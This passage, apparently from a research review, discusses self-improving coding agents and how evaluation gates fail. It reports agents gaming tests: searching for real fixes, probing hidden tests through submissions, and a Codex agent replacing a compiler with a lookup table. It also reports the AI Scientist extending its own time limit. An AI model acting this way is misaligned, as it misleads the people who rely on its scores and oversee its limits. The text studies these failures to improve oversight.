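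Some agents look for the answer instead of changing the test. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from large open-source projects in a sealed environment with the solutions removed. Nearly every model tried to recover the real fix, for example from the project's later history or from elsewhere on the machine, though Claude Opus 4.8 essentially did not. More models tended to try this on harder tasks. None tried it on two of the tasks, which were to correct an email address in a file header and to add a missing file type. Gui also counted some milder behaviour that a human engineer might engage in, such as trying to read the project's current source code online.

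Even easily detected cheating can make a score hard to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success, which is the figure a gate based only on the raw score would have used. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of the model's ability.

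### Passing the tests without doing the job

An agent can also mislead a gate without touching the tests or looking for answers. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined those features in ways that the specification already required. The gap is

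Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the average gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps on average.

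Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case where a program scores higher on visible tests than on hidden ones, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. A more typical case was an incomplete database with separate code for each type of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not work together.

When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents additional tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on a C compiler. Even a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It failed mainly by accepting invalid programs, which the test suite used during development had never checked for.

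An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, looked at agents that repeatedly improve a piece of code. In 73.8% of runs on graphics-processor code and 46.8% on algorithm problems, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. The hidden test for graphics-processor code was a full training run, and a routine can be faster on its own but make no difference to that run. On the graphics-processor tasks, the gap between visible and hidden success rates widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Asking the agent to review its history for signs of gaming helped in some settings, but in one it raised the rate on algorithm problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

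The clearest deliberate exploit in SpecBench came from a Codex agent working on the C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler and kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

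## What happens when the agent rewrites its planner and control loop

An agent can also get around a limit on its work without touching a test. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, which used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write the code and run it. Sakana AI reported that the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script, and the company's blog post, quoted in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, describes two cases. In one run, the script kept launching itself. In another, the experiments overran their time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

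The AI Scientist was probably editing an experiment here rather than a harness. The released code keeps the experiment script separate from the program that runs it, and the AI Scientist's job was to rewrite the script. Its instructions did not mention the time limit. The models it used are also long out of date. But an agent that is allowed to edit its planner faces the same choice whenever a run hits a limit. It can raise the limit or waste less work, and raising the limit is usually the easier edit.

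### How a planner edit changes the evidence

An edit to a tool changes what happens when the model uses that tool. An edit to the planner changes how long every run lasts, when it stops, and which files and test results the agent examines on the way. The next diagnosis reads the logs of those runs, so the planner also shapes the evidence for the next edit. If Lₜ stands for the logs of round t, then

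Lₜ = L(θ, hₜ) and h′ = edit(hₜ, Lₜ).

Suppose an agent tends to lose track of its files around turn 15, and we vary its turn limit while keeping the model and tasks the same. With a limit of 12 turns, the fault will not appear in any log. With a limit of 28, it may become the most common failure, and the editor will start work on the memory code. With a limit of eight, most runs may end before the agent has tested anything, and the editor will see a verification problem.

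### More turns or less text

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment shows both responses to a turn limit. Their starting agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash in a small harness, usually spent its 12 turns re-reading large files and then ran out. Stronger Gemini models wrote the harness edits, working from the same logs for each method. One method rewrote all four files at once, with no validation and no limit on text. Another changed one file at a time and put each change through a gate. Shah and Kathrotia then scored the finished harnesses on 40 held-out SWE-bench Lite tasks, first with the original model and then with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon:

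| Harness | Turn limit | Solved, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved, Gemini 4 Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 12 | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 | 140,400 |
| Written rules added | 12 | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 | 143,900 |
| All files rewritten at once | 28 | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 | 284,700 |
| One file at a time, with a gate | 12 | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 | 64,800 |

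The unrestricted rewrite raised the turn limit to 28 and left recent file and shell outputs at full length. The gated search kept the limit at 12, shortened old outputs, let the agent view part of a file at a time, and blocked it from finishing without a test. Both harnesses solved far more tasks than the original, but the gated one used about a tenth as much text as the rewrite.

Extra turns are expensive because the model processes the whole prompt again each time. If every turn adds a tokens, a run of n turns processes about

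a × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. That is 78a for 12 turns and 406a for 28, or 5.2 times as much. The measured increase over the starting harness was 3.9 times, which fits if some runs ended early. One run used more than 2.8 million tokens, but without it the average would still be about 390,000.

Forty tasks are enough to show that both searches helped, but far too few to rank them. The gated harness solved 14 more tasks than the original, a difference of about four standard errors. The difference between the two searches' 17 and 16 successes has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so either harness could be better by a wide margin. The same is true of the 12 and 15 successes with the stronger model. The gated search also used 100 task runs, while the rewrite used 24. The gated harness's lower cost per task could come from the gate, from editing one file at a time or from the longer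 search.

Unverified stops rose from three of 20 runs to six of 20 under the written rule. This is even weaker evidence, and it doesn't establish that the rule made things worse. If the rule had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 45% of the time. Token use fell by almost half, which suggests that the agent did stop sooner. With Gemini 4 Argon, no run on those 20 tasks stopped unverified, with or without the rule.

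### Edits that work alone and fail together

Editing one part at a time also helps because the parts of a harness depend on each other. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of an output filter that removes the error trace a new check needs.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks. Its test runs print about 400 lines, usually with the error location near the middle. One edit adds a filter that keeps only the first and last 50 lines of any output. This leaves more room in the prompt, and the agent solves 43 tasks. Another edit, tested on the original harness, adds a check that reads the error location and sends the agent back to the right file. With this edit, the agent solves 46.

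In the combined harness, the filter runs before the check. The check now finds a failure but no location, so it keeps sending the agent back with nothing to work on. Runs that used to finish hit the turn limit, and the agent solves only 38 tasks. With J for the number of tasks solved, the interaction between the edits is

I = J(both) − J(filter) − J(check) + J(neither) = 38 − 43 − 46 + 40 = −11.

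If the edits' effects had added up, I would be zero and the combined harness would solve 49. The next diagnosis would probably be that many runs ran out of turns. An editor could easily respond by raising the turn limit, which would leave the real fault unfixed and make each failed run use more turns.

Testing every combination of edits soon becomes impractical, since five edits can form 32 harnesses. In *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead divided a terminal agent's harness into five modules and evolved each one separately from the same starting point. The modules were the main loop, tool use, the handling of new output, the handling of past conversation, and the check for whether the task is complete. After combining the results, they ran one more stage to repair conflicts, in which the editing model could make at most one coherent repair at a time and could not add capabilities.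 It was instructed to prefer removing duplicated mechanisms to writing new ones.

They compared this with two ways of editing everything together, using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, and the same 120 practice tasks. Five modules with three passes each, plus one pass for repairs, made 16 passes, so the other methods also got 16. Each finished harness attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks three times:

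| Harness | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 47.6% | 58.4% | 30.3% | 34.7 |
| Main loop edited alone | 50.6% | 64.0% | 34.8% | 40.4 |
| Output handling edited alone | 49.8% | 65.2% | 33.7% | 22.5 |
| Completion check edited alone | 49.4% | 65.2% | 31.5% | 31.1 |
| Five modules edited together | 44.2% | 61.8% | 24.7% | 44.3 |
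| Whole harness edited, no modules | 46.4% | 64.0% | 24.7% | 29.0 |
| Five modules edited separately, then combined | 52.4% | 65.2% | 36.0% | 35.6 |

Editing each of the five modules alone improved the score, and editing the main loop helped most. Editing all five together did not improve the score. The agent solved more tasks at least once, but it solved fewer reliably.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The score of 46.4% is 1.1 points below the starting harness's, a difference of only three successful runs out of 267. Wu and colleagues give a 95% interval for this difference that excludes zero, but their other figures imply more variation. The number of tasks solved at least once rose by five, and the number solved every time fell by five. Those changes alone imply a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the loss. The evidence that joint editing wasted the budget is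 therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the harness worse.

Editing the modules separately did not remove their interactions either. The five modules' gains added up to 11.6 points when each was tested alone, but together they gained only 4.9 points. Some edits may have solved the same problem, and others may still have interfered with each other. Wu and colleagues do not report a score for the combined harness before the repair stage, so it is unclear how many conflicts that stage resolved.

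Their cases also show how a planner edit can help. One task was to build an old version of the video program FFmpeg so that it linked to three named libraries. The agent linked one of them, then twice declared the task complete without running a command. An edit to the main loop made the harness show the task's requirements again and prompt the agent for new checks whenever it did this. In a later pass, the agent wrote a script to check the links, and all three runs succeeded. The harness had changed in other ways by then, so the edit may not fully explain the improvement.

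In this harness, the completion module only recommends whether to stop. The main loop normally follows the recommendation, but an evolved loop can override it. An edit to the planner could therefore disable a correct check without changing the check's code, and a reviewer who read only that code would see nothing wrong.

Stricter interfaces catch some of these conflicts. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a harness in which new code can attach at eight fixed points, each with its own permissions. For example, code that runs after a tool call may change the tool's result, while code at the end of a step may only read. The harness stops with an error if code breaks these rules. That would prevent many accidental changes, but not the conflict in the invented example, because an output filter is allowed to change a tool's result.

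*HarnessX* also found that a single harness may not suit every kind of task. Scores rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 points on average over all 15. But on GAIA, whose questions are varied, repeated edits to one harness stopped helping. Scores improved again with separate variants for different tasks, with a gain of 13.6 points and no decline over 15 rounds. A planner that works longer on every task may help with one group of questions and harm another, and this can be invisible in an average score.

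### When the improvement procedure is editable

The outer loop also has a planner, the procedure that reads past results and decides what to edit next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this was a fixed prompt to a separate model. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made it part of the code that the agent can rewrite. The paper's system, HyperAgents, builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and has the same lead author. Each version combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. A change to the meta agent therefore affects how all of that version's descendants look for improvements.

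The researchers started with a task agent that made a single call to a model and returned the answer. The initial meta agent had a command shell, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It could also see where earlier results were stored and how many rounds remained.

On the full Polyglot benchmark of coding exercises, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7% with the same models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The gains are similar, so letting the agent edit its improvement procedure had no clear benefit on coding. One would expect this if skill at coding already carries over to skill at editing an agent.

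That link is weaker in other fields, where being good at the task does not make an agent good at rewriting code. Zhang and colleagues tried two. In one, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The search used a walking task, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets:

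| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| HyperAgents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| HyperAgents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
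| HyperAgents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 on paper review is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. One later version accepted almost every paper, which would score about 0.5. The robot result is qualitatively more impressive, because the rewards usually made the robot jump, while the obvious choice, rewarding height, only made it stand tall.

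The comparison with a fixed meta agent shows that self-editing greatly improved a crude procedure, but not that the result was better than a good procedure designed by people. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison for that claim, and its scores did not differ significantly from HyperAgents' scores in either field. HyperAgents clearly saved the work of adapting the system by hand.

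### How the new procedures used evidence

To use past results, the meta agents gave themselves performance records, a memory file and code that summarised earlier evaluations. One version also planned according to the number of rounds left. It instructed the editor to consider fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained, and to make bug fixes and cautious adjustments when two or fewer remained.

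Memory can help an agent correct its own mistakes. In one run, version 64 predicted 61% of paper decisions correctly, but version 66 predicted only 52% because it accepted 94% of the papers. In its notes, the agent attributed this to an earlier edit that had softened the wording of the review instructions, and the next edit added explicit reasons for rejection. In a similar case, accuracy recovered from 49% to 63% after the harness detected that it was accepting almost everything. The score alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the reviews had become too lenient.

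Such code can also mislead the meta agent when it makes later edits. One printed function is meant to summarise recent evaluations, but it reads the last ten files returned by a Python search, which aren't guaranteed to be in date order. The summary could therefore describe old results as recent. This wouldn't affect the official scores, but the meta agent could spend its next round repairing a fault that an earlier version had already fixed.

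To find out whether the improvement procedures were useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and measured the gain from 50 rounds of edits:

imp@50 = best test score after 50 rounds − starting test score,

where validation tasks determined which version counted as best. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0. With both the meta agent and the task agent from earlier runs, the gain was 0.63. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.62, while moving only the task agent gave 0.10. The useful part was clearly the procedure for making edits, although correcting the answer format again accounts for some of the gain.

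The advantage shrank over a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with a transferred agent reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. An improved procedure can save many rounds without leading to a much better final agent. This is some evidence against runaway improvement, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their system accelerates itself. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they think may be because the tasks and scoring were fixed.

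### What stayed fixed

HyperAgents could change its prompts, tools, memory, logging and control flow, including how often it called the model. It could not change the base model, the task data, the evaluator or the total number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change how the system chose parents from the archive. The researchers fixed these parts to keep runs comparable and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. These limits protect the official score, but the agent can still change some of what it uses to interpret that score. In an audit, Wang and colleagues flagged possible tampering in 73.6% of HyperAgents iterations.

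A smaller experiment opened the choice of parents. It started with random selection and let the agents replace it. In every run they soon arrived at a version of a well-known rule that adds a bonus for agents with few children:

score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where N is the total number of children, n is the number belonging to this agent and c sets the size of the bonus. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the final score was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with editable selection and 0.532 with the fixed rule that people had designed. The intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance, but there is no sign that opening this part helped.

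The design also carries an unusual risk because the newest version in the archive chooses the next parents, whether or not it performs well. A faulty selection rule could therefore direct the search as soon as it entered the archive.

### What opening this layer gains and costs

The main benefit of letting an agent rewrite its planner and control loop is that it can fix faults that other edits cannot reach. For example, a better file viewer won't help an agent that stops before testing its work, and better task prompts won't help a meta agent that never reads past results. The ModularRSI results suggest that the main loop is worth editing, and HyperAgents shows that an editable improvement procedure can adapt to a new field without a person redesigning it.

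Planner edits make comparisons harder to interpret, because an edited planner may simply use more computation. Zhang and colleagues counted rounds, not compute, and note that evolved agents could do more work within a round. Planner edits also make failures harder to trace, because they change every run and every log at once. It therefore makes sense to let the agent edit its planner but to keep time limits, token limits and complete logs outside the agent's control.

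A decisive experiment would compare three versions of one system, all with the same starting harness, model and total token budget. The system could edit neither its planner nor its improvement procedure in the first version, only its planner in the second, and both in the third. Researchers would repeat each search at least ten times and score the finished harnesses on hidden tasks, allowing the same amount of computation for each task. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference around a 40% success rate, with 80% power, would take about 1,500 independent runs per version, compared with the 40 in Shah and Kathrotia's test.

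A further test could isolate how the new planner affects the evidence used for later edits. Researchers would run the old and new planners on the same tasks, give each set of logs to the same fixed editor, and have it improve the same harness. If the new planner's logs led to better edits, letting the agent rewrite its planner would have improved the search for edits as well as the agent. If the new planner solved more tasks but its logs led to worse edits, the rewrite would have helped the agent in this round but hurt it in later ones.

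## When small deviations grow and when they die out

Most small faults in software do little lasting damage because someone fixes them or a later rewrite happens to delete them. In a self-editing agent, a fault can also affect how the agent writes its next version.

Faults accumulate if the loop keeps the edits that contain them, the gate cannot detect them, and new ones enter faster than old ones are removed. To multiply, faults must also affect later edits or how the gate evaluates those edits. A clumsy file viewer slows every run but causes no further faults. An output filter that deletes error messages is more dangerous, because the agent may then wrongly attribute a failure to the turn limit and make a second bad edit.

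Wang and colleagues found flagged edits that stayed in the ancestry of the best agents for dozens of rounds. This shows that loops keep such edits, but not that the edits produce new faults. Agents that write reusable instructions for themselves, called skills, provide some evidence that errors are passed on. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which deleting the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had already inherited their errors.

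### How faults enter and leave

An invented model shows how much removal matters. Suppose that a new fault enters with probability p in each round, and that the loop removes each existing fault with probability r. The expected number of faults is then

Nₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)Nₜ + p,

which settles at p/r. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the agent ends up with two faults on average. With r = 0, it has 16 after 80 rounds, and the number keeps rising.

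Now suppose that each fault also causes b new ones per round. A fault lasts 1/r rounds on average, so over its lifetime it produces R = b/r others. These are the expected numbers of faults, again with p = 0.2:

| Removal rate r | New faults caused per fault, b | R | After 10 rounds | After 80 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 4 |
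| 0 | 0 | undefined | 2.0 | 16 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 194 | No limit |

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for faulty code changes that spread through connected software. When this ratio, R, is below 1, the faults that follow from one bad change die out after a few steps. R may change, because coding agents can create new routes for faults to spread. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar ratio for capability gains. When it is above 1, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. The two ratios may change independently, so an agent whose gains are levelling off may still be accumulating faults.

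A gate that accepts any edit with a higher score can let bad edits in by chance. If two versions are equally good and each has an even chance of answering any question correctly, the newer one will score higher on a 40-question test about 46% of the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 that could edit only their prompts. When no large improvement was available, the gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. None of the largest model's accepted edits helped, but its accuracy ended where it began, so useless edits can accumulate without doing much damage.

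Fewer studies measure how quickly deviations are removed. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) planted bugs in agents' framework code and counted the rounds until repair. Agents that learned from each other's experience took 1.4 rounds on average, while a Darwin Gödel Machine agent evolving alone took 5. If the chance of repair is the same in every round, these averages correspond to removal rates r of about 0.7 and 0.2. The averages come from only five trials, and these bugs probably disrupt the agent's work in obvious ways. A fault that raises the measured score may have a removal rate near zero.

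Agents can sometimes find less obvious faults by comparing what a component did with what it was meant to do. *Organon* (2026) describes a scientific-discovery agent whose regression check never flagged a regression on one programming-contest problem, because the check counted every legal output as a completed tree. After the agent fixed this, the corrected check detected a new version that had completed twelve fewer trees than its parent.

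### Faults that survive detection

A self-improvement loop can detect a fault, have a repair available and still keep using the faulty version. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Darwin Gödel Machine group) studied this with programs that check permissions before acting. One optimisation stored the result of a permission check and reused it until the user's access token changed. This was safe until the researchers added a rule that let someone withdraw permission without changing the token.

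New tests exposed the fault, but in 22 of 48 search histories, selection by old scores kept the same unsafe program through 100 edits, even though the archive held a correct alternative in every case. All 22 came from searches with GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers refreshed the stored scores and continued the search to 60 edits, all 48 selected programs passed the original test suite, but three were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

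The removal rate is therefore a product:

r = chance of detection × chance of a repair once detected × chance that the loop selects the repair.

A loop can detect 90% of faults and write repairs for half of those, but r is still zero if old scores always favour the faulty version.

Rejecting bad proposals did not remove an existing fault. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposed replacements failed the tests. A rule that kept the current program left all 14 unsafe, while a rule that restored the original program made all 14 safe. Zhang and colleagues also found that editing the original program led to recovery more often than editing the faulty one, although the advantage varied between models. This is fairly direct evidence that a fault can hinder later edits.

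### A recurrence for drift

Counting faults ignores their size. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, instead model drift as a quantity D that changes each round:

Dₜ₊₁ ≈ L × (Dₜ + μ),

where μ is the average gain in quality per round and L determines how much drift carries over. If L is below 1, drift settles at

Lμ / (1 − L).

With μ = 0.1, the limit on drift is 0.1 for L = 0.5 and 0.9 for L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, drift grows without limit. At L = 1.1, drift that starts at zero passes 6 after 20 rounds.

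This recurrence is an assumed approximation, and Sahoo and colleagues never estimate L. It also doesn't follow from their definition of L, which limits how much drift can change when quality changes by a given amount. That definition allows drift to rise by Lμ every round without settling. With μ = 0.1 and L = 0.5, drift could reach 1 after 20 rounds, while the recurrence settles at 0.1.

Quality can't keep rising at a constant rate either. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove that if every round improves a quality score with a fixed maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero. If μ is 0.1 for ten rounds and zero for the next ten, drift falls from 0.59 to 0.20 over the second ten when L = 0.9. When L = 1.1, it rises from 1.8 to 4.5, even though the agent has stopped improving. They argue more generally that a frozen model guarantees an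 eventual ceiling on quality, but not that the agent will behave steadily until then.

The experiment in SAHOO did not involve a harness. The model Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles. Sahoo and colleagues compared later answers with the original ones using a weighted index:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution.

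Each term measures a difference from the starting point. The last term compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The index cannot exceed 1, so a drift of 6 does not correspond to any measured value.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

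Average drift rose at first, levelled off by the third to fifth cycle and stayed below the alarm threshold of 0.44. This would fit a value of L below 1, but the system stopped a run when drift crossed its threshold, which would keep the average down whatever the value of L. Sahoo and colleagues did not run a comparison without the safeguards. Drift trended upwards in 68 of the 189 tasks. The paper puts the share of tasks that converged at 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites the experiment as evidence of shifts over a limited sequence of updates and treats longer sequences as an open question.

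### Change is not the same as damage

SAHOO's index rises when an answer changes, even if the change corrects a mistake. Damage can also continue after the text has almost stopped drifting. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models rewrote expert-written skills 30 times without tests or a gate, and agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

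On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the pass rate was on average 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Guo and colleagues also measured how far the skills' wording was from what each model would write without seeing the expert's version. That distance fell from 1.37 to 1.19 over the first five rewrites and was 1.22 after thirty. Judged by this distance alone, the skills would have seemed stable after the fifth rewrite, although the pass rate was still falling.

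The models tended to delete what they would not have written themselves. On average across three benchmarks, 84% of the items a model always included in its own versions survived rewriting, compared with 23% of the items it never included. Restoring the items it never included recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench, so the rewriting caused much of the decline.

The damage slowed even though no gate removed these faults. The pass rate fell by about one point per round between rounds 1 and 5, and about 0.15 points per round after that. One likely reason is that a skill has only so much useful content to lose. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, accuracy ended at 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% the models achieved without a skill, so a damaged skill can be worse than none.

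### A rising score and a worsening agent

Moser and colleagues proved that no gate can judge every individual update correctly. They also studied a series of updates, and their Proposition 2 describes an agent that gets worse even though every accepted update raises its measured score. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate and without one fault causing another.

Take ten tasks and an evaluator with a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another:

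| Accepted updates | Correct within the limit (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The evaluator counts a slow answer as a failure, so it records no change when a slow correct answer becomes a wrong one. Each update also adds one fast success, so the gate accepts it. The process stops after five updates because no slow successes remain to replace with fast ones.

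A longer time limit exposes the loss because the slow answers then count. The first version scores 10 and the next scores 9, so the gate would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit in ordinary rounds and a longer one occasionally. In this example, checking with the longer limit after every two updates would catch the decline after at most two lost tasks, and the system could return to an earlier version. It is an open question how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the timing of these checks.

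Proposition 2 shows that such a series of updates can exist, not that it is common. The Self-Improving Coding Agent gained early on from faster editing under its five-minute limit, but this doesn't mean that it lost slow successes. Rerunning its saved versions with a longer limit would show whether it did.

Gains from successive edits add up under stricter conditions. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require each edit to gain more on failed tasks than it might lose elsewhere. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the time, and an edit may change its expected score on the tasks it used to pass by up to five points on average. A five-point drop on those tasks would lower the overall score by three points, so the edit must add more than three points through the failed tasks. They prove that, with high probability, the total gain is at least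 the sum of the gains guaranteed for the accepted edits.

The theorem requires the same distribution of tasks throughout, fresh reference data after each accepted edit and, like the SGM gates, a limit on the total chance of error. A 5% limit spread evenly over 80 rounds would allow about a 0.06% chance of error per round. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the reward as the evaluator defines it. If the reward counts only fast answers, it can rise as guaranteed while the agent solves fewer tasks.

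### Changing evaluators and biased ones

The evaluator in Proposition 2 has the same blind spot in every round. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluator drift, in which the criteria for judging updates change. The paper uses "selection distortion" to mean that evaluation favours the wrong updates. Either evaluator drift or a biased evaluator that stays fixed can cause it.

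Rescoring a saved version of the agent under the same test conditions can reveal evaluator drift. It would in the hypothetical example of the script that ignored timeouts, because the score rose while the agent still solved the same tasks.

Rescoring would not reveal the bias in Proposition 2, because the same evaluator would give every version the same score as before. Detecting the bias requires an evaluator that doesn't share it, such as one with a longer time limit. Restoring the old script fixes the first problem, but correcting a biased evaluator requires new tests or different criteria.

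An evaluator sometimes has to change. In the permission experiment, the new tests were correct, and the trouble came from scores given before they were introduced. Whenever the tests change, builders should keep the old ones for comparison and rescore every version that could still run or become the parent of a new version.

### Measuring which regime a system is in

Long-term growth is hard to predict from short runs. In the model with p = 0.2 and no spreading, the expected number of faults after ten rounds is 1.3 if r = 0.1 and 2.0 if r = 0. Chance could easily hide that difference. After 80 rounds, the expected numbers are 2 and 16.

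Researchers could estimate how often faults enter by comparing a random sample of accepted versions with their parents, using the same kind of reruns as for confirmed tampering. They could estimate removal by planting two kinds of faults, ones that lower the measured score and ones that don't, and recording when the loop detects each fault, when it repairs it and when it stops using it. Faults that don't lower the score are the more important test, because they give the gate no basis for rejecting them.

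Measuring R requires paired runs, in which researchers would copy one version, plant a fault in one of the copies, and give both the same tasks and budget. Let E be the average number of extra faults that ever appear in the faulty copy's descendants, not counting the planted one. E includes faults caused by other extra faults, so in a long run it settles at R / (1 − R) if R is below 1, which gives R = E / (1 + E). For example, if E settles at 1, R is 0.5. If E never levels off, R is 1 or more. If each copy also gains about four faults by chance, estimating E with a standard error of 0.2 would take at least about 200 pairs. Gong and colleagues also propose removing the original source of a fault while keeping everything the agent has since learned or built, then checking whether the harm remains. That would distinguish inherited faults from faults caused by repeated exposure to the same source.

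A frozen copy of the agent is a useful control. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares an evolving agent with one that receives the same stream of tasks but makes no lasting updates, and subtracts any loss that both show. Without this control, researchers could mistake harder tasks or chance variation for drift.

The gate's own contribution is measurable if the system keeps the proposals it rejects. Gong and colleagues define it as

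selection shift = average risk of selected edits − average risk of proposed edits.

If two equally likely proposals cause harm in 10% and 30% of cases, their average risk is 20%. A gate that always selects the second raises the risk to 30%, a shift of +10 percentage points. A positive shift means the gate is making the problem worse. A shift near zero with a high average risk suggests that the problem comes from the model that writes the edits.

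Disagreements between these measurements can help identify what is going wrong. If R is below 1 but the number of faults keeps rising over a long run, the loop is probably removing too few of the faults that enter independently. If the measured score rises while a fixed outside evaluator reports a decline, the agent is getting worse in a way the gate doesn't detect, even if R is zero.

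## Errors that were kept and passed on in actual systems

A gate can make an agent worse if the answers used to compute its score are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several cases from production systems that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. In these systems, one model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt, and the loop kept or discarded each version based on its score, which a third model often assigned. These loops were simpler than ones that rewrite a whole harness because they edited only prompts, but they used the same kind of rule to decide which changes to keep.

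### A wrong label and a silent default

One fault began in a program that turned human reviewers' notes into the expected answers for test cases. The program labelled a clause compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement it labelled compliant lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required.

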